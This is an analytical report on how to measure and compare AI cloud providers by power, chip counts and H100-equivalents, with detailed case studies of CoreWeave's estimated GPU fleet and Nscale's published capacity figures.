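# Measuring and comparing AI cloud providers: computing capacity, hardware and customers

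## AI cloud providers and the quantities that describe them

An AI cloud provider is a company that rents out AI chips, along with the servers, networks and buildings needed to run them. AI chips are processors suited to the large amounts of arithmetic that AI models require. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, though Google and Amazon also design their own (the TPU and Trainium, respectively). Customers use the chips over the internet, either to train a new model or to run a finished one (inference).

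Some customers pay a posted price per GPU-hour. Larger ones negotiate contracts, often with a minimum annual spend, and the terms are often private. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, Bank of Italy, 2026) describes both arrangements and notes that the biggest providers don't publish AI revenue separately from revenue for ordinary cloud services such as web hosting. No public register lists their chips either. Anyone estimating the size of an AI cloud therefore has to count physical resources, mainly megawatts and chips, and then work out whose they are.

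### Types of provider

Hyperscalers are the largest technology companies with data centres around the world: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. According to Epoch AI, a research group that maintains public databases on AI computing, their chips are rented to outside customers, used by their own AI labs, and used for products such as advertising recommendations. Epoch AI cannot say which of these uses takes the largest share, so a hyperscaler's total stock of chips is a poor measure of its cloud business. For Microsoft, that total can also leave out part of the cloud business, because the company rents capacity from smaller providers and re-rents it to its own customers. Meta has mainly used its computing capacity itself, so Carpinelli and colleagues call it a "quasi-hyperscaler". That may change, as Dina (2026), in *Zuckerberg*, reported in July that Meta's chief executive had confirmed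 the company was exploring the sale of AI computing.

Neoclouds are newer companies that sell almost only AI computing, such as CoreWeave and Nebius. Many offer "bare metal", meaning direct use of a server with little software on top. McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* counts more than 100 worldwide, with 10 to 15 operating at meaningful scale in the United States. In *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (2025), Nanos, Nishball and Shen of the research firm SemiAnalysis tracked 209 GPU clouds and rated 84 of them. The totals depend a good deal on whether they include very small firms and firms that own no hardware. ABI Research, a market-research firm, notes that some neoclouds build their own data centres, others rent data-centre space, and others own no hardware and re-rent GPUs from a bigger provider. Re-renters add no chips to the world's stock, so a list that includes their capacity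 as well as their suppliers' counts the same machines twice.

Hyperscalers are also the neoclouds' anchor customers, according to McKinsey, and some neoclouds get more than half their revenue from one or two buyers.

AI developers with spare chips have recently begun renting them out. SpaceX bought xAI, the maker of the Grok models, in early 2026, and with it a set of large data centres around Memphis, Tennessee. In May, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to take all the capacity at one of them, Colossus 1. The deal covered more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, as Ji reported in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. By late November SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting AI computing to Anthropic and Google, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*. Its AI unit had also held talks about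 leasing capacity to Microsoft, as The Information reported in *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*. SpaceX is probably now renting out more than its spare capacity. How a company should be classified can change within months, and so can the use of its chips. Elon Musk has said that SpaceX may end the Anthropic deal early if it gives enough notice.

### The ownership chain

Several companies are involved in running a single Nvidia GPU at Stargate Abilene, a large campus in Texas. Crusoe, a data-centre developer, built the campus and acts as landlord. Epoch AI's record of the site lists American Electric Power as the energy company. Oracle owns the GPU and runs it as part of its cloud service. OpenAI is Oracle's customer and uses the GPU to answer questions that people type into ChatGPT.

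Several companies can correctly count the same computing capacity as theirs. Crusoe can list a building in its portfolio, Oracle can put the chips inside it on its balance sheet, and OpenAI can include the same megawatts in the capacity it has available. Adding these figures together counts the same GPUs three times. A usable record therefore has to distinguish between the owner, which has title to the chips, the operator, which runs them as a service, and the user, whose workloads run on them.

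The chain can be longer than this. An older entry in Epoch AI's data quotes an expectation that Oracle would lease an Abilene cluster to Microsoft, which would then rent it to OpenAI. A site can also have more than one owner. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, SpaceX's larger Memphis site, but Epoch AI credits all of it to xAI for simplicity. A company may also own its chips outright but have pledged them to a lender as security for a loan.

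Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell their own customers access to Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, which they run in their own data centres. One could count the chips involved as the developer's computing, since its model runs on them, or as the cloud company's, since the developer may have no power to move them to other work. More data would not settle which to choose. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) follows each developer's own accounting, and says the choice affects the estimate for OpenAI or Anthropic by around 10–25%.

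### Power

The most common measure of a data centre is its electrical power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). IT power is the peak power that a site can supply to its computers and network equipment. Facility power is larger, because it includes cooling, losses in power conversion, lighting and other building loads. The ratio between the two is the peak PUE, from "power usage effectiveness":

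peak PUE = facility power capacity ÷ IT power capacity

Ordinary PUE divides the energy a facility consumes over a period such as a year by the energy its IT equipment consumes. It tends to be slightly lower than peak PUE because a cooling system needs its full capacity only on the hottest days. Google's data centres averaged an ordinary PUE of 1.09 in 2025. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 at hyperscalers and 1.4 elsewhere unless it has evidence otherwise. The 99 sites in its database have a total capacity of 20.4 GW of facility power and 15.7 GW of IT power, a ratio of 1.3. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity because machines stand idle or need maintenance.

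IT power includes more than the GPUs. Nvidia rates its B200, a Blackwell-generation GPU, at 1,200 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.53 to cover the processors and other parts in the same server, then by 1.14 to cover network switches and other equipment outside it, which gives about 2,090 watts of IT power per GPU. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the whole facility draws about 2,930 watts per GPU. The GPU itself accounts for only about 41% of that, so misreading what a press report's "megawatts" cover can produce an error of more than a factor of two.

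### Stages of construction

A capacity figure in megawatts can also refer to any of four stages. Announced capacity appears in a press release or a plan. Contracted capacity is power that the provider has secured by lease or agreement, whether or not anything has been built. Capacity counts as installing while crews fit and test the equipment, and as active once it is switched on and customers can use it.

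Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Marble NC* follows a small site through these stages. In June 2024, the landlord, Core Scientific, announced that CoreWeave would receive about 70 MW at a former cryptocurrency-mining facility in North Carolina. By March 2026, Core Scientific had delivered two of three halls, with 37 MW and about 15,000 GPUs, and the third was still being commissioned. It completed the handover that May, at about 65 MW. In April 2026, someone could therefore have cited a document for a capacity of 70 MW, 65 MW or 37 MW.

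The gap can be much wider for a whole company. CoreWeave had more than 850 MW active at the end of 2025 and about 3.1 GW contracted, about 3.6 times as much, according to company figures reported by btw.media. Rankings also change with the stage being compared. Colossus 2 has the most IT power in operation, at 1,246 MW, but comes fifth when Epoch AI ranks sites by planned final capacity. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin leads that ranking, with 2,263 MW due in 2028. Companies also define the stages themselves, and their definitions differ.

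Nvidia records revenue when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer, often a server manufacturer, and the chips may not start running for weeks or months. Because of this deployment lag, a count based on sales includes chips that are not yet in use. Epoch AI usually assumes a lag of about one quarter when it infers which chips a new data centre contains.

### Chip counts and H100-equivalents

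Product names can make chip counts ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 is a "superchip" that contains two B200 GPUs, and its GB200 NVL72 server rack holds 36 of these superchips, or 72 GPUs. A report of "50,000 GB200s" could therefore mean 50,000 GPUs or 100,000. In Epoch AI's experience, industry sources who write "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 GPUs, but Epoch AI checks each case against other evidence.

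Even a correct count says little if the chips differ. The H100-equivalent, or H100e, puts them on one scale by comparing their rated speed with that of the Nvidia H100, a widely used chip of the earlier Hopper generation:

H100e = number of chips × (8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ 1,979 trillion)

The H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second for 8-bit arithmetic, in which each number takes up eight binary digits. Nvidia's data sheets normally print double that figure because they assume "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the calculations and that most work cannot use. Epoch AI halves the printed number. Halving it for one chip but not for another makes the comparison wrong by a second factor of two.

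A Blackwell GPU in a GB200 system comes out at 2.53 H100e. With that, and with IT power of about 1.5 kW for an H100 and 2.1 kW for a Blackwell GPU, one can turn power into computing capacity. The H100 figure comes from Nvidia's server specifications, and CoreWeave's filings imply nearly the same value. Here is the calculation for a data centre with 100 MW of facility power and a peak PUE of 1.25:

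| Step | If all chips are H100s | If all chips are Blackwell GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| IT power (÷ 1.25) | 80 MW | 80 MW |
| IT power per chip | 1.5 kW | 2.1 kW |
| Number of chips | about 53,000 | about 38,000 |
| H100e per chip | 1 | 2.53 |
| Total H100e | about 53,000 | about 96,000 |

The same building has 28% fewer chips in the Blackwell case but 80% more computing capacity. Correctly identifying the chip generation and what "chip" refers to is worth far more effort than refining the PUE. A peak PUE of 1.4 instead of 1.25 lowers the Blackwell total to about 86,000 H100e, and 1.2 raises it to about 100,000. Treating the 100 MW as IT power gives about 120,000, and mistaking the 38,000 GPUs for superchips with two GPUs each gives 192,000.

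The arithmetic fits real sites fairly well. According to Musk's statements and later additions, Colossus 1 has about 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 B200s. Counting each H100 or H200 as 1 H100e and each B200 as 2.53 gives 276,000 H100e, the total in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. The fit is looser at Marble. Its 15,000 GPUs in March 2026 would amount to 38,000 H100e, but Epoch AI lists 43,000, which is about what 36 MW of IT power would run at Epoch AI's standard watts per chip. The two figures differ by 13%, even though the landlord had published both the power and the approximate chip count.

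### What H100e leaves out

H100e measures only peak arithmetic speed, so it does not account for differences in memory. The H200 counts as exactly one H100e because its arithmetic is no faster than the H100's, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80. The H200 is better for inference with a large model, where the chip spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory.

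H100-equivalent (H100e) counts also leave out networking, as Colossus 1 illustrates. According to people familiar with the matter in a Bloomberg report, SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models on three sites together, but the links from Colossus 1 to the other two, more than ten miles away, were too slow. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report, and *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (凤凰网科技, 2026) relays it in more detail in Chinese. Colossus 1 also mixes Hopper and Blackwell chips. Chips in a large training run have to keep in step, so the fast ones wait and the whole cluster runs at nearly the pace of the slowest. An earlier Tom's Hardware article, *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, blamed this mixture for making the site unsuitable for training Grok, and described Anthropic's use of it as inference. Anthropic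 pays $1.25 billion a month, according to Constantin, for 276,000 H100e that SpaceX had struggled to use as intended.

The choice of number format favours some chips over others. Epoch AI uses 8-bit arithmetic because, as far as it knows, most leading training runs do. Inference often uses 4-bit numbers, and Blackwell GPUs have fast circuits for these that the H100 lacks, so the figure of 2.53 probably understates their advantage in 4-bit inference. For older chips with no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit rating instead.

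Another quantity is utilisation, the share of its rated speed that a chip achieves in practice. A chip would reach its rated speed only if it never waited for data, never broke down and always had work. No chip does, and providers seldom publish how close theirs come.

H100e is still useful because it captures differences that power does not, and the choice of unit can change which site ranks higher. Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana has more IT power than Stargate Abilene (1,037 MW against 824 MW) but fewer H100e (818,000 against 1,019,000), because Amazon's Trainium2 chips do less 8-bit arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's Blackwells.

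### Who needs the data, and what a record should hold

Forecasters use these numbers to judge how far AI development can grow before it runs short of power or money. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if trends continue, the leading system of 2030 will need two million chips and 9 GW of power. Policymakers want to know which companies and countries control the capacity. Customers care less about a provider's total than about how many chips of the right kind are available and well connected. Investors want to see contracted power become active power. Epoch AI names investors among the intended readers of its data-centre database, but warns against using its separate estimates of chip ownership to value a company's assets, because it assigns ownership informally.

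For these readers to compare providers, each entry needs a date, the parties in their separate roles, the power and its stage, the chips, and a note of how sure the researcher is. Two of the sites above would look like this:

| Field | Colossus 1 | Marble |
|---|---|---|
| Date of record | June 2026 | July 2026 |
| Landlord | SpaceX | Core Scientific |
| Chip owner | SpaceX | CoreWeave |
| User | Anthropic (announced) | OpenAI (speculative) |
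| Stage | Active | Active |
| IT power | 340 MW | 65 MW |
| Chips | About 230,000 H100s, H200s and B200s | About 31,000 B200s, inferred from power |
| H100e | 276,000 | 79,000 |

"Speculative" is the weakest of Epoch AI's three labels, after "confident" and "likely". Its database has an IT power figure for every site, though many are estimates. It lists a chip owner for 90% of sites, a user for 74% and an energy company for only 20%. It has no separate fields for the landlord, the cloud operator or a provider's ties to a government, such as state ownership or funding. The entries describe individual sites, so a record of a whole provider would also need the company's total contracted power and its backlog, the revenue customers have promised in signed contracts for services not yet delivered.

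## CoreWeave: estimating a chip fleet from company filings

In March 2025, CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, which required it to file a prospectus, called an S-1, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The S-1 gave the number of GPUs CoreWeave had at the end of 2022, 2023 and 2024, along with the power that supplied them. For 2025, CoreWeave published its power every quarter but no GPU counts. Epoch AI used the earlier GPU and power figures to estimate how many GPUs the 2025 power supplied. It estimates that CoreWeave had about 497,000 GPUs in operation at the end of 2025, or 781,000 H100e.

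### Watts per GPU

| End of year | GPUs | Active power | Average per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17,000 | 10 MW | 588 W |
| 2023 | 53,000 | 70 MW | 1,321 W |
| 2024 | 250,000 | 360 MW | 1,440 W |

An H100 draws up to 700 W by itself, before the rest of the server, so the fleet of 2022 must have consisted mostly of older and smaller cards. Epoch AI leaves that year out. For the newer chips it looks at what CoreWeave added during 2024, because the older cards then drop out of the calculation:

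(360 − 70 MW) ÷ (250,000 − 53,000 GPUs) = 290 MW ÷ 197,000 = 1,472 W per GPU

This is the power of one Hopper GPU (an H100 or H200) and its share of the supporting equipment, provided that CoreWeave retired nothing in 2024 and added only Hoppers. The second condition is nearly true of the market as a whole, since Epoch AI estimates that 95% of the GPUs Nvidia sold that year were Hoppers.

A second estimate uses no CoreWeave data. Nvidia's specifications put an H100 server at 1,275 W per GPU, and multiplying by the usual 1.14 for equipment outside the server gives 1,454 W. The two estimates differ by about 1%.

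That agreement is good evidence that CoreWeave's "active power" means IT power rather than facility power, which the filings leave unclear. Epoch AI assumes IT power because companies of this kind usually report it. If the megawatts were facility power, at a peak PUE of 1.4, each Hopper would need about 2,040 W, and 290 MW would run about 142,000 GPUs, fewer than the 197,000 CoreWeave added.

The inputs are still too imprecise to support so close a match. In testimony to the US Senate, CoreWeave described the same fleet as "more than 250,000 GPUs", so the count is a round number. If the true figure were anywhere between 245,000 and 255,000, the estimate per GPU would lie between 1,436 and 1,510 W. Some of the GPUs also may not have been Hoppers. The Next Platform's *CoreWeave’s 250,000-Strong GPU Fleet Undercuts The Big Clouds* describes the fleet as mostly H100s, with some H200s and some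 GB200s, which contain Blackwell GPUs. Futuriom's *CoreWeave IPO Filing Offers a Glimpse Inside* (2025) also lists GB200 systems, but Epoch AI has CoreWeave deploying its first Blackwells in early 2025. Even if Blackwells had made up 5% of the 2024 additions, the estimate for a Hopper would fall only from 1,472 to about 1,440 W.

Epoch AI estimates how many H100s CoreWeave added in 2023 from the company's power figures. It assumes that CoreWeave retired half of its 2022 fleet, which freed 5 MW, so new GPUs used 65 MW of the year-end total. At 1,472 W each, that is 44,200 H100s. CoreWeave's disclosed GPU count supports the assumption, since 8,500 remaining older cards and 44,200 H100s add up to 52,700, close to the 53,000 it reported. If CoreWeave had retired nothing, the 36,000 GPUs it added would have needed 1,667 W each, which is too much for an H100.

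The Hoppers from 2023 and 2024 therefore total about 241,000, but Epoch AI uses 249,000 in its final sum. The extra 8,000 or so are probably the remaining chips from 2022, which Epoch AI had meant to exclude. Counting them as Hoppers adds about 1% to the final H100e total.

### From megawatts to chips in 2025

CoreWeave's active power grew by 490 MW in 2025, with more than half of the increase in the fourth quarter. Estimating how many GPUs this represents requires knowing which models CoreWeave added.

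| Quarter of 2025 | Active power at end | Added | Assumed deployment lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 420 MW | 60 MW | 1.0 quarter |
| Second | 470 MW | 50 MW | 1.0 quarter |
| Third | 590 MW | 120 MW | 0.8 quarter |
| Fourth | 850 MW | 260 MW | 0.4 quarter |

The candidates are Hoppers, B200s and B300s. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 uses 2,080 W of IT power and a B300, a later Blackwell chip, uses 2,258 W. CoreWeave doesn't publish its mix of the three, so the model assumes the company bought them in the same proportions as Nvidia's customers outside China overall.

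As a hypothetical example, if half of the new GPUs running on the first quarter's 60 MW were Hoppers and half were B200s, the average GPU would need 1,776 W, and the 60 MW would run about 34,000 GPUs. These would amount to 60,000 H100e, since a B200 counts as 2.53. If all were Hoppers, the same power would run about 41,000 GPUs, which would amount to only 41,000 H100e. In the mixed case, the B200s are half of the GPUs but use 59% of the power. Epoch AI corrects for this difference when it divides each quarter's megawatts among chip types.

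The deployment lag determines which quarter's Nvidia sales to use in the estimate. Nvidia sold more Blackwells and fewer Hoppers as 2025 went on, so assuming a shorter lag gives a newer fleet, with fewer GPUs but more H100e. Fairly direct evidence supports a lag of one quarter early in the year. Nvidia first recorded substantial B200 revenue in the last quarter of 2024, and CoreWeave made its GB200 racks generally available in February 2025. CoreWeave's earnings presentations also showed about three months between buying a GPU and earning money from it.

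Epoch AI uses a shorter lag for the second half of the year, mainly because of cost. At $30,000–40,000 or more per GPU, buying a whole quarter's worth in advance would have left CoreWeave with billions of dollars of idle hardware. Epoch AI also relies on a statement by CoreWeave's management that it had deployed over 50,000 Grace Blackwells (the GPUs in GB200 and GB300 systems) "within weeks" of getting access to the building.

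That second piece of evidence is weaker than it looks because it gives the time from an available building to a working GPU, whereas the model needs the time starting from the GPU's sale. The difference matters when a building is late, as happened here. Gerut (2025), in *CoreWeave’s earnings report highlights $56 billion in contracted revenue*, reported that a data-centre developer had fallen behind schedule and that CoreWeave had cut its capital spending plan for the year to $12–14 billion. Chips ordered for a late building wait longer unless their delivery is also delayed, and the spending cut may mean that some deliveries were. A five-week lag in the fourth quarter is possible, but the opposite assumption, that the lag grew, is about as easy to defend.

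To put a range on the result, Epoch AI runs the calculation 10,000 times in a Monte Carlo simulation, each time drawing new values for three uncertain inputs: Nvidia's sales of each chip, the lag, and the share of a Blackwell system's IT power that goes to the GPUs. The simulation gives about 247,000 GPUs added in 2025, with a 90% interval of 237,000 to 258,000. The interval for added computing capacity is 508,000 to 556,000 H100e. The new GPUs therefore average roughly 2.15 H100e each, about the average for a mix of one Hopper for every three Blackwells.

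Adding the earlier fleet gives the headline figures: about 497,000 GPUs and 781,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 758,000 to 805,000 H100e.

### Do the cross-checks confirm it?

Epoch AI checks its fleet estimate in two ways. First, it calculates what the fleet would have earned in 2025, assuming hourly prices of $2 per Hopper GPU and $3 per Blackwell, 80% utilisation, and new GPUs starting up evenly through each quarter. The result is $4.93 billion (interval $4.65–5.23 billion). CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* gives revenue of $5.1 billion.

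Reported revenue is independent of the megawatt and chip-mix figures, so comparing it with modelled revenue tests the estimate, but mostly the part CoreWeave had already disclosed. That part is the 249,000 GPUs from before 2025, which would earn about $3.5 billion on these assumptions, or 71% of the modelled total. The number of GPUs added in 2025 is uncertain, and most of them arrived late in the year. Those that started in the fourth quarter had been running for only about six weeks on average by the end of the year, and they account for perhaps $0.33 billion. If half of them didn't exist, modelled revenue would fall by about $0.16 billion, no more than the gap between the model and the accounts.

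The prices and the utilisation rate are also uncertain enough that the fleet estimate could be well off even though the revenue figures agree. CoreWeave's customers mostly sign take-or-pay contracts, which charge them for reserved capacity whether or not they use it, so CoreWeave could well bill for more than 80% of its GPU-hours. At 95%, the same fleet at the same prices would earn about $5.9 billion. The $5.1 billion also includes storage and software sales, which the modelled figure leaves out. The agreement between the two figures rules out a fleet half or twice the estimated size, but it probably doesn't rule out much else.

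The second check uses the ratio of H100e to power at Stargate Abilene. Epoch AI estimates that the campus had 590 MW of IT power and about 510,000 H100e in March 2026, or 864 H100e per megawatt. Multiplying by CoreWeave's 850 MW gives 734,000 H100e. Epoch AI describes this as in line with its main estimate, though it is 6% lower and outside the 90% interval.

A bigger problem with this check is that Abilene's figure of 864 H100e per megawatt is far too low for the chips it uses. Abilene runs on Blackwells, and by the model's own watts per chip, a megawatt of B200s provides about 1,220 H100e, compared with about 680 for Hoppers. Abilene should therefore be near the top of that range. CoreWeave's figure of 919 is reasonable because about half of its GPUs at the end of 2025 were Hoppers from 2023 and 2024.

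The 590 MW is most likely mislabeled facility power. The 510,000 H100e correspond to about 202,000 Blackwell GPUs, so each would have about 2,930 W, which is the facility power of a B200 at a peak PUE of 1.4. The campus's more recent figures of 824 MW of IT power and 1,019,000 H100e give 1,237 H100e per megawatt, as expected for Blackwells. At that ratio, CoreWeave's 850 MW would yield 1.05 million H100e, about 35% above the main estimate. That isn't a reason to raise the estimate, because CoreWeave also has many Hoppers. But the original agreement seems to have occurred because two errors, the wrong kind of power and the wrong mix of chips, happened to cancel.

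Even a corrected version wouldn't be a very independent check on the estimate, because both would use the same definition of an H100e and part of the same method for estimating the number of chips from power.

### The GPUs in storage

The 781,000 H100e figure covers only chips in operation. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave also owned GPUs that were waiting for data centre space. Epoch AI adds an estimate of these because the total is meant for its *AI Chip Owners* data explorer, which tracks who owns chips rather than who uses them.

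CoreWeave forecast about 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026, double the 850 MW it had at the start of the year. First-quarter capital spending of $6–7 billion, out of $30–35 billion for the year, suggests that 17–23% of the growth, or 145–200 MW, would come in that quarter. Assuming a lag of 0.4 quarters between buying GPUs and activating them, CoreWeave would have bought the GPUs for the first 40% of that growth, or 58–80 MW, before the quarter began.

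According to Epoch AI's methodology, this step "adds 79,000 GPUs", mostly Blackwells, and the total stock is about 520,000 GPUs, or 852,000 H100e. These numbers can't all be right, because adding 79,000 to 497,000 makes 576,000.

At 2,080–2,258 W each, 58–80 MW would run 26,000 to 38,000 Blackwell GPUs, with a midpoint of about 32,000. At 2.53 H100e per GPU, that midpoint equals roughly 80,000 H100e, so the 79,000 is most likely a count in H100e mislabeled as GPUs. The published totals fit this reading far better than a count of 79,000 GPUs, since they rise by only 23,000 GPUs and 71,000 H100e. The text still had the discrepancy in June 2026.

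A second explanation is hard to rule out. The whole first quarter's growth, about 172 MW, would run about 80,000 Blackwells, so someone who forgot to take 40% of it would also get about 79,000, this time correctly labelled as GPUs. The two explanations give nearly the same number because 40% of 2.53 is almost exactly 1. On either explanation, the totals are roughly sound, but the 79,000 should not be used as a GPU count.

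The coincidence does show how much the estimate depends on the lag. If CoreWeave was still buying a full quarter ahead, as it apparently did in early 2025, it had about 80,000 GPUs in storage rather than 30,000, and its total stock was nearer to 980,000 H100e than 852,000. The forecast of first-quarter growth was about right. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Reports $2.58 Billion Q2 2026 Revenue Amid Infrastructure Expansion* (2026) gives 1.5 GW of active power at the end of June 2026, after nearly 500 MW of growth in the second quarter. CoreWeave must have had about 1 GW at the end of March, so it added around 150 MW in the first quarter.

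### Errors outside the interval

The interval of 758,000 to 805,000 H100e extends only about 3% either side of the estimate, which is very narrow for a company that published no chip count that year. It is exactly as wide as the interval for the 2025 additions alone, so the simulation must treat the 249,000 earlier GPUs as a known quantity. Leaving out uncertainty about the earlier GPUs is a minor omission because CoreWeave disclosed that fleet, but the omissions for 2025 are more serious.

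The largest is the assumption that CoreWeave bought what everyone else bought. The simulation varies Nvidia's sales of each chip, but not how far CoreWeave's purchases departed from them. There are reasons to expect a departure. CoreWeave describes itself as consistently among the first to offer new hardware, and it may have taken more Blackwells than the average buyer. Here is what two other mixes would do to the total, using B200s for all of the Blackwells:

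| GPUs added in 2025 | Number added | Total fleet in H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Half Hoppers, half B200s | 276,000 | 736,000 |
| Published estimate | 247,000 | 781,000 |
| All B200s | 236,000 | 845,000 |

Both alternatives fall outside the 90% interval. Neither is far-fetched, and the all-Blackwell case is closer to how CoreWeave presents itself.

Epoch AI also uses this sales mix, and the same method of calculating watts per chip, to estimate the computing capacity that OpenAI uses. The estimates for CoreWeave and OpenAI may therefore look consistent only because they share an assumption.

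The simulation also assumes that active power means IT power. The evidence for this is strong for 2024, when one can divide active power by a GPU count, but there is no such count for 2025. If the 490 MW added in 2025 were facility power at a peak PUE of 1.25, the additions would shrink by a fifth and the total would be about 675,000 H100e. This possibility is remote, since nothing suggests that CoreWeave changed its definition, but outsiders can't rule it out from the power figures alone.

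The model may overcount working GPUs because it assumes that all active power capacity has GPUs installed. CoreWeave added 260 MW in the fourth quarter, and some of that power may have been available before all the racks were running. If 25% of the new capacity had no GPUs yet, the operating fleet would be about 30,000 GPUs (76,000 H100e) smaller than estimated. Many of those GPUs would presumably be in storage, so the error would affect the count of working chips more than the count of chips owned.

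Retirements look much less important. CoreWeave rents out whole clusters for about four years on average and then moves the older GPUs to inference, according to Lockwood, whose online notes on the company draw on its filings. CoreWeave expects to keep older generations running beside new ones, including the Ampere chips that came before Hopper. Rising prices give it good reason to do so. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports management's statement that prices for Ampere and Hopper GPUs were 30–50% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second.

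Retirements would also change this estimate, lowering the GPU count but raising total computing capacity. The estimate holds total power at the disclosed figure, so each retired Hopper frees power for part of a Blackwell. If CoreWeave had replaced 5% of its older fleet this way, it would have about 3,600 fewer GPUs and 10,000 more H100e.

A range of about 700,000 to 850,000 H100e seems more realistic for the fleet in operation at the end of 2025, though this is a judgement rather than a model output. The range is still narrow for an estimate of this kind, mostly because of CoreWeave's disclosures.

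### Active power in 2026

CoreWeave has doubled its active power since then. It added more than 200 MW in the third quarter of 2026, which took it above 1.7 GW, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). It reached that level by September, though it had forecast it for December, and now expects more than 1.85 GW at the end of the year.

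| End of | Active power | Contracted power |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 590 MW | 2.9 GW |
| December 2025 | over 850 MW | 3.1 GW |
| March 2026 | about 1 GW (inferred) | – |
| June 2026 | 1.5 GW | 3.7 GW |
| September 2026 | over 1.7 GW | over 4.6 GW |

The September 2025 row comes from CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Contracted power grew by more gigawatts than active power over the year, so the gap between them widened from 2.3 GW to 2.9 GW.

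If the 850 MW added in 2026 runs B200s, that would be another 409,000 GPUs, for a total of about 906,000 GPUs and 1.8 million H100e in September 2026. The true GPU count is probably somewhat lower, because B300s need more power. CoreWeave has also brought online its first racks of Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell. As these spread, the figures used for watts and H100e per chip in 2025 will no longer be accurate.

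The revenue check is more useful for this later fleet than it was for 2025, because GPUs added since the end of 2024 would account for 78% of modelled revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A serious error in their number should therefore produce a noticeable gap between modelled and reported revenue. The model keeps prices at $2 and $3 an hour and utilisation at 80%, and assumes that power rose evenly from 1.5 to 1.7 GW. It gives revenue of about $4.0 billion for the quarter, or about $3.8 billion if all the GPUs added in 2026 were B300s. CoreWeave reported $3.66 billion.

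The model's estimate is 5–9% too high, even though CoreWeave raised its prices by about 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter. Most of its customers are on multi-year contracts, so the increases may have applied to only a small part of the fleet. Customers on older contracts may also pay less than $2 or $3 an hour, or some of the active megawatts may not yet have been generating revenue. CoreWeave could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing a GPU count again.

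## Nebius, IREN, Oracle and Nscale: whether published capacity figures can be compared

CoreWeave once published power and GPU counts for the same dates, which its competitors rarely do. They publish capacity under labels such as "active", "connected", "contracted" and "delivered".

A provider's published capacity can be far higher than the capacity it has running. In March 2026 Nscale, a London-based neocloud, gave its "current capacity" as over 1 GW in a press release carried by AAP, an Australian news agency. At the end of August it had 55 MW running. Also in August, The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO* (2026) gave its capacity as 831 MW "today", with about 25,000 chips running. Those figures imply 33 kW per chip, around 15 times what a Blackwell GPU needs. Most of the gigawatt was power for data centres that Nscale had yet to open, and Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale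 announces another $2bn of funding* more accurately called it a development pipeline.

### What Nscale means by "active"

The 55 MW figure comes from the S-1 that Nscale filed in September 2026 to sell shares in New York. The figure covered five active sites with 25,000 GPUs, according to ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026), a Russian trade report. Nscale defines an "Active" site as "online and revenue generating", according to State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources*, notes on GPU counts worldwide.

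This definition excludes empty buildings, GPUs waiting for power and clusters that no customer pays for yet. Under this definition, State of AI Report could count more than 12,600 GB300 GPUs at Sines, Portugal, as deployed. It lists another 2,304 Nscale GPUs at Glomfjord, Norway, only as announced. Service there was due to start in August 2025, but nobody has confirmed that it did.

A site can be active while most of it is unbuilt. Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus* (2026) estimates 33 MW of IT power at Sines in July 2026 and projects 233 MW by the third quarter of 2027. The projected figure is four times Nscale's total active capacity for all five sites, so Nscale must be counting only the part of Sines that is in use.

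The definition leaves unclear whether the 55 MW is IT or facility power, but the GPU count strongly suggests IT power. The 55 MW works out to 2.2 kW per GPU. A B300, the GPU in a GB300 system, needs about 2.26 kW of IT power, or 3.2 kW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4. If the 55 MW were facility power at that PUE, Nscale would have 39 MW of IT power. The Sines GPUs would use 28 MW of that, leaving under 0.9 kW for each of the others, which is too little even for an H100. If all the others were Hopper GPUs, the fleet would need about 47 MW of IT power. Active IT power was therefore probably between 47 and 55 MW, unless Nscale has many chips older than Hopper.

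By November, when Nscale amended its filing, it had seven active sites and 50,000 GPUs, but it did not disclose their total megawatts. At 2.2 kW per GPU, the 50,000 GPUs would need about 110 MW. In a 2025 event listing, Nscale had expected to have 250 MW commissioned by the fourth quarter of 2026.

### What "contracted" covers

Nscale's headline figure is 1.37 GW of "active and contracted" capacity at 31 August 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026). Nscale also claims 10 GW of "potential" power at sites it owns or controls for the long term. The 1.37 GW seems to exclude a letter of intent with Microsoft for up to 1.35 GW in West Virginia, because that capacity and Nscale's Texas lease would together exceed 1.37 GW.

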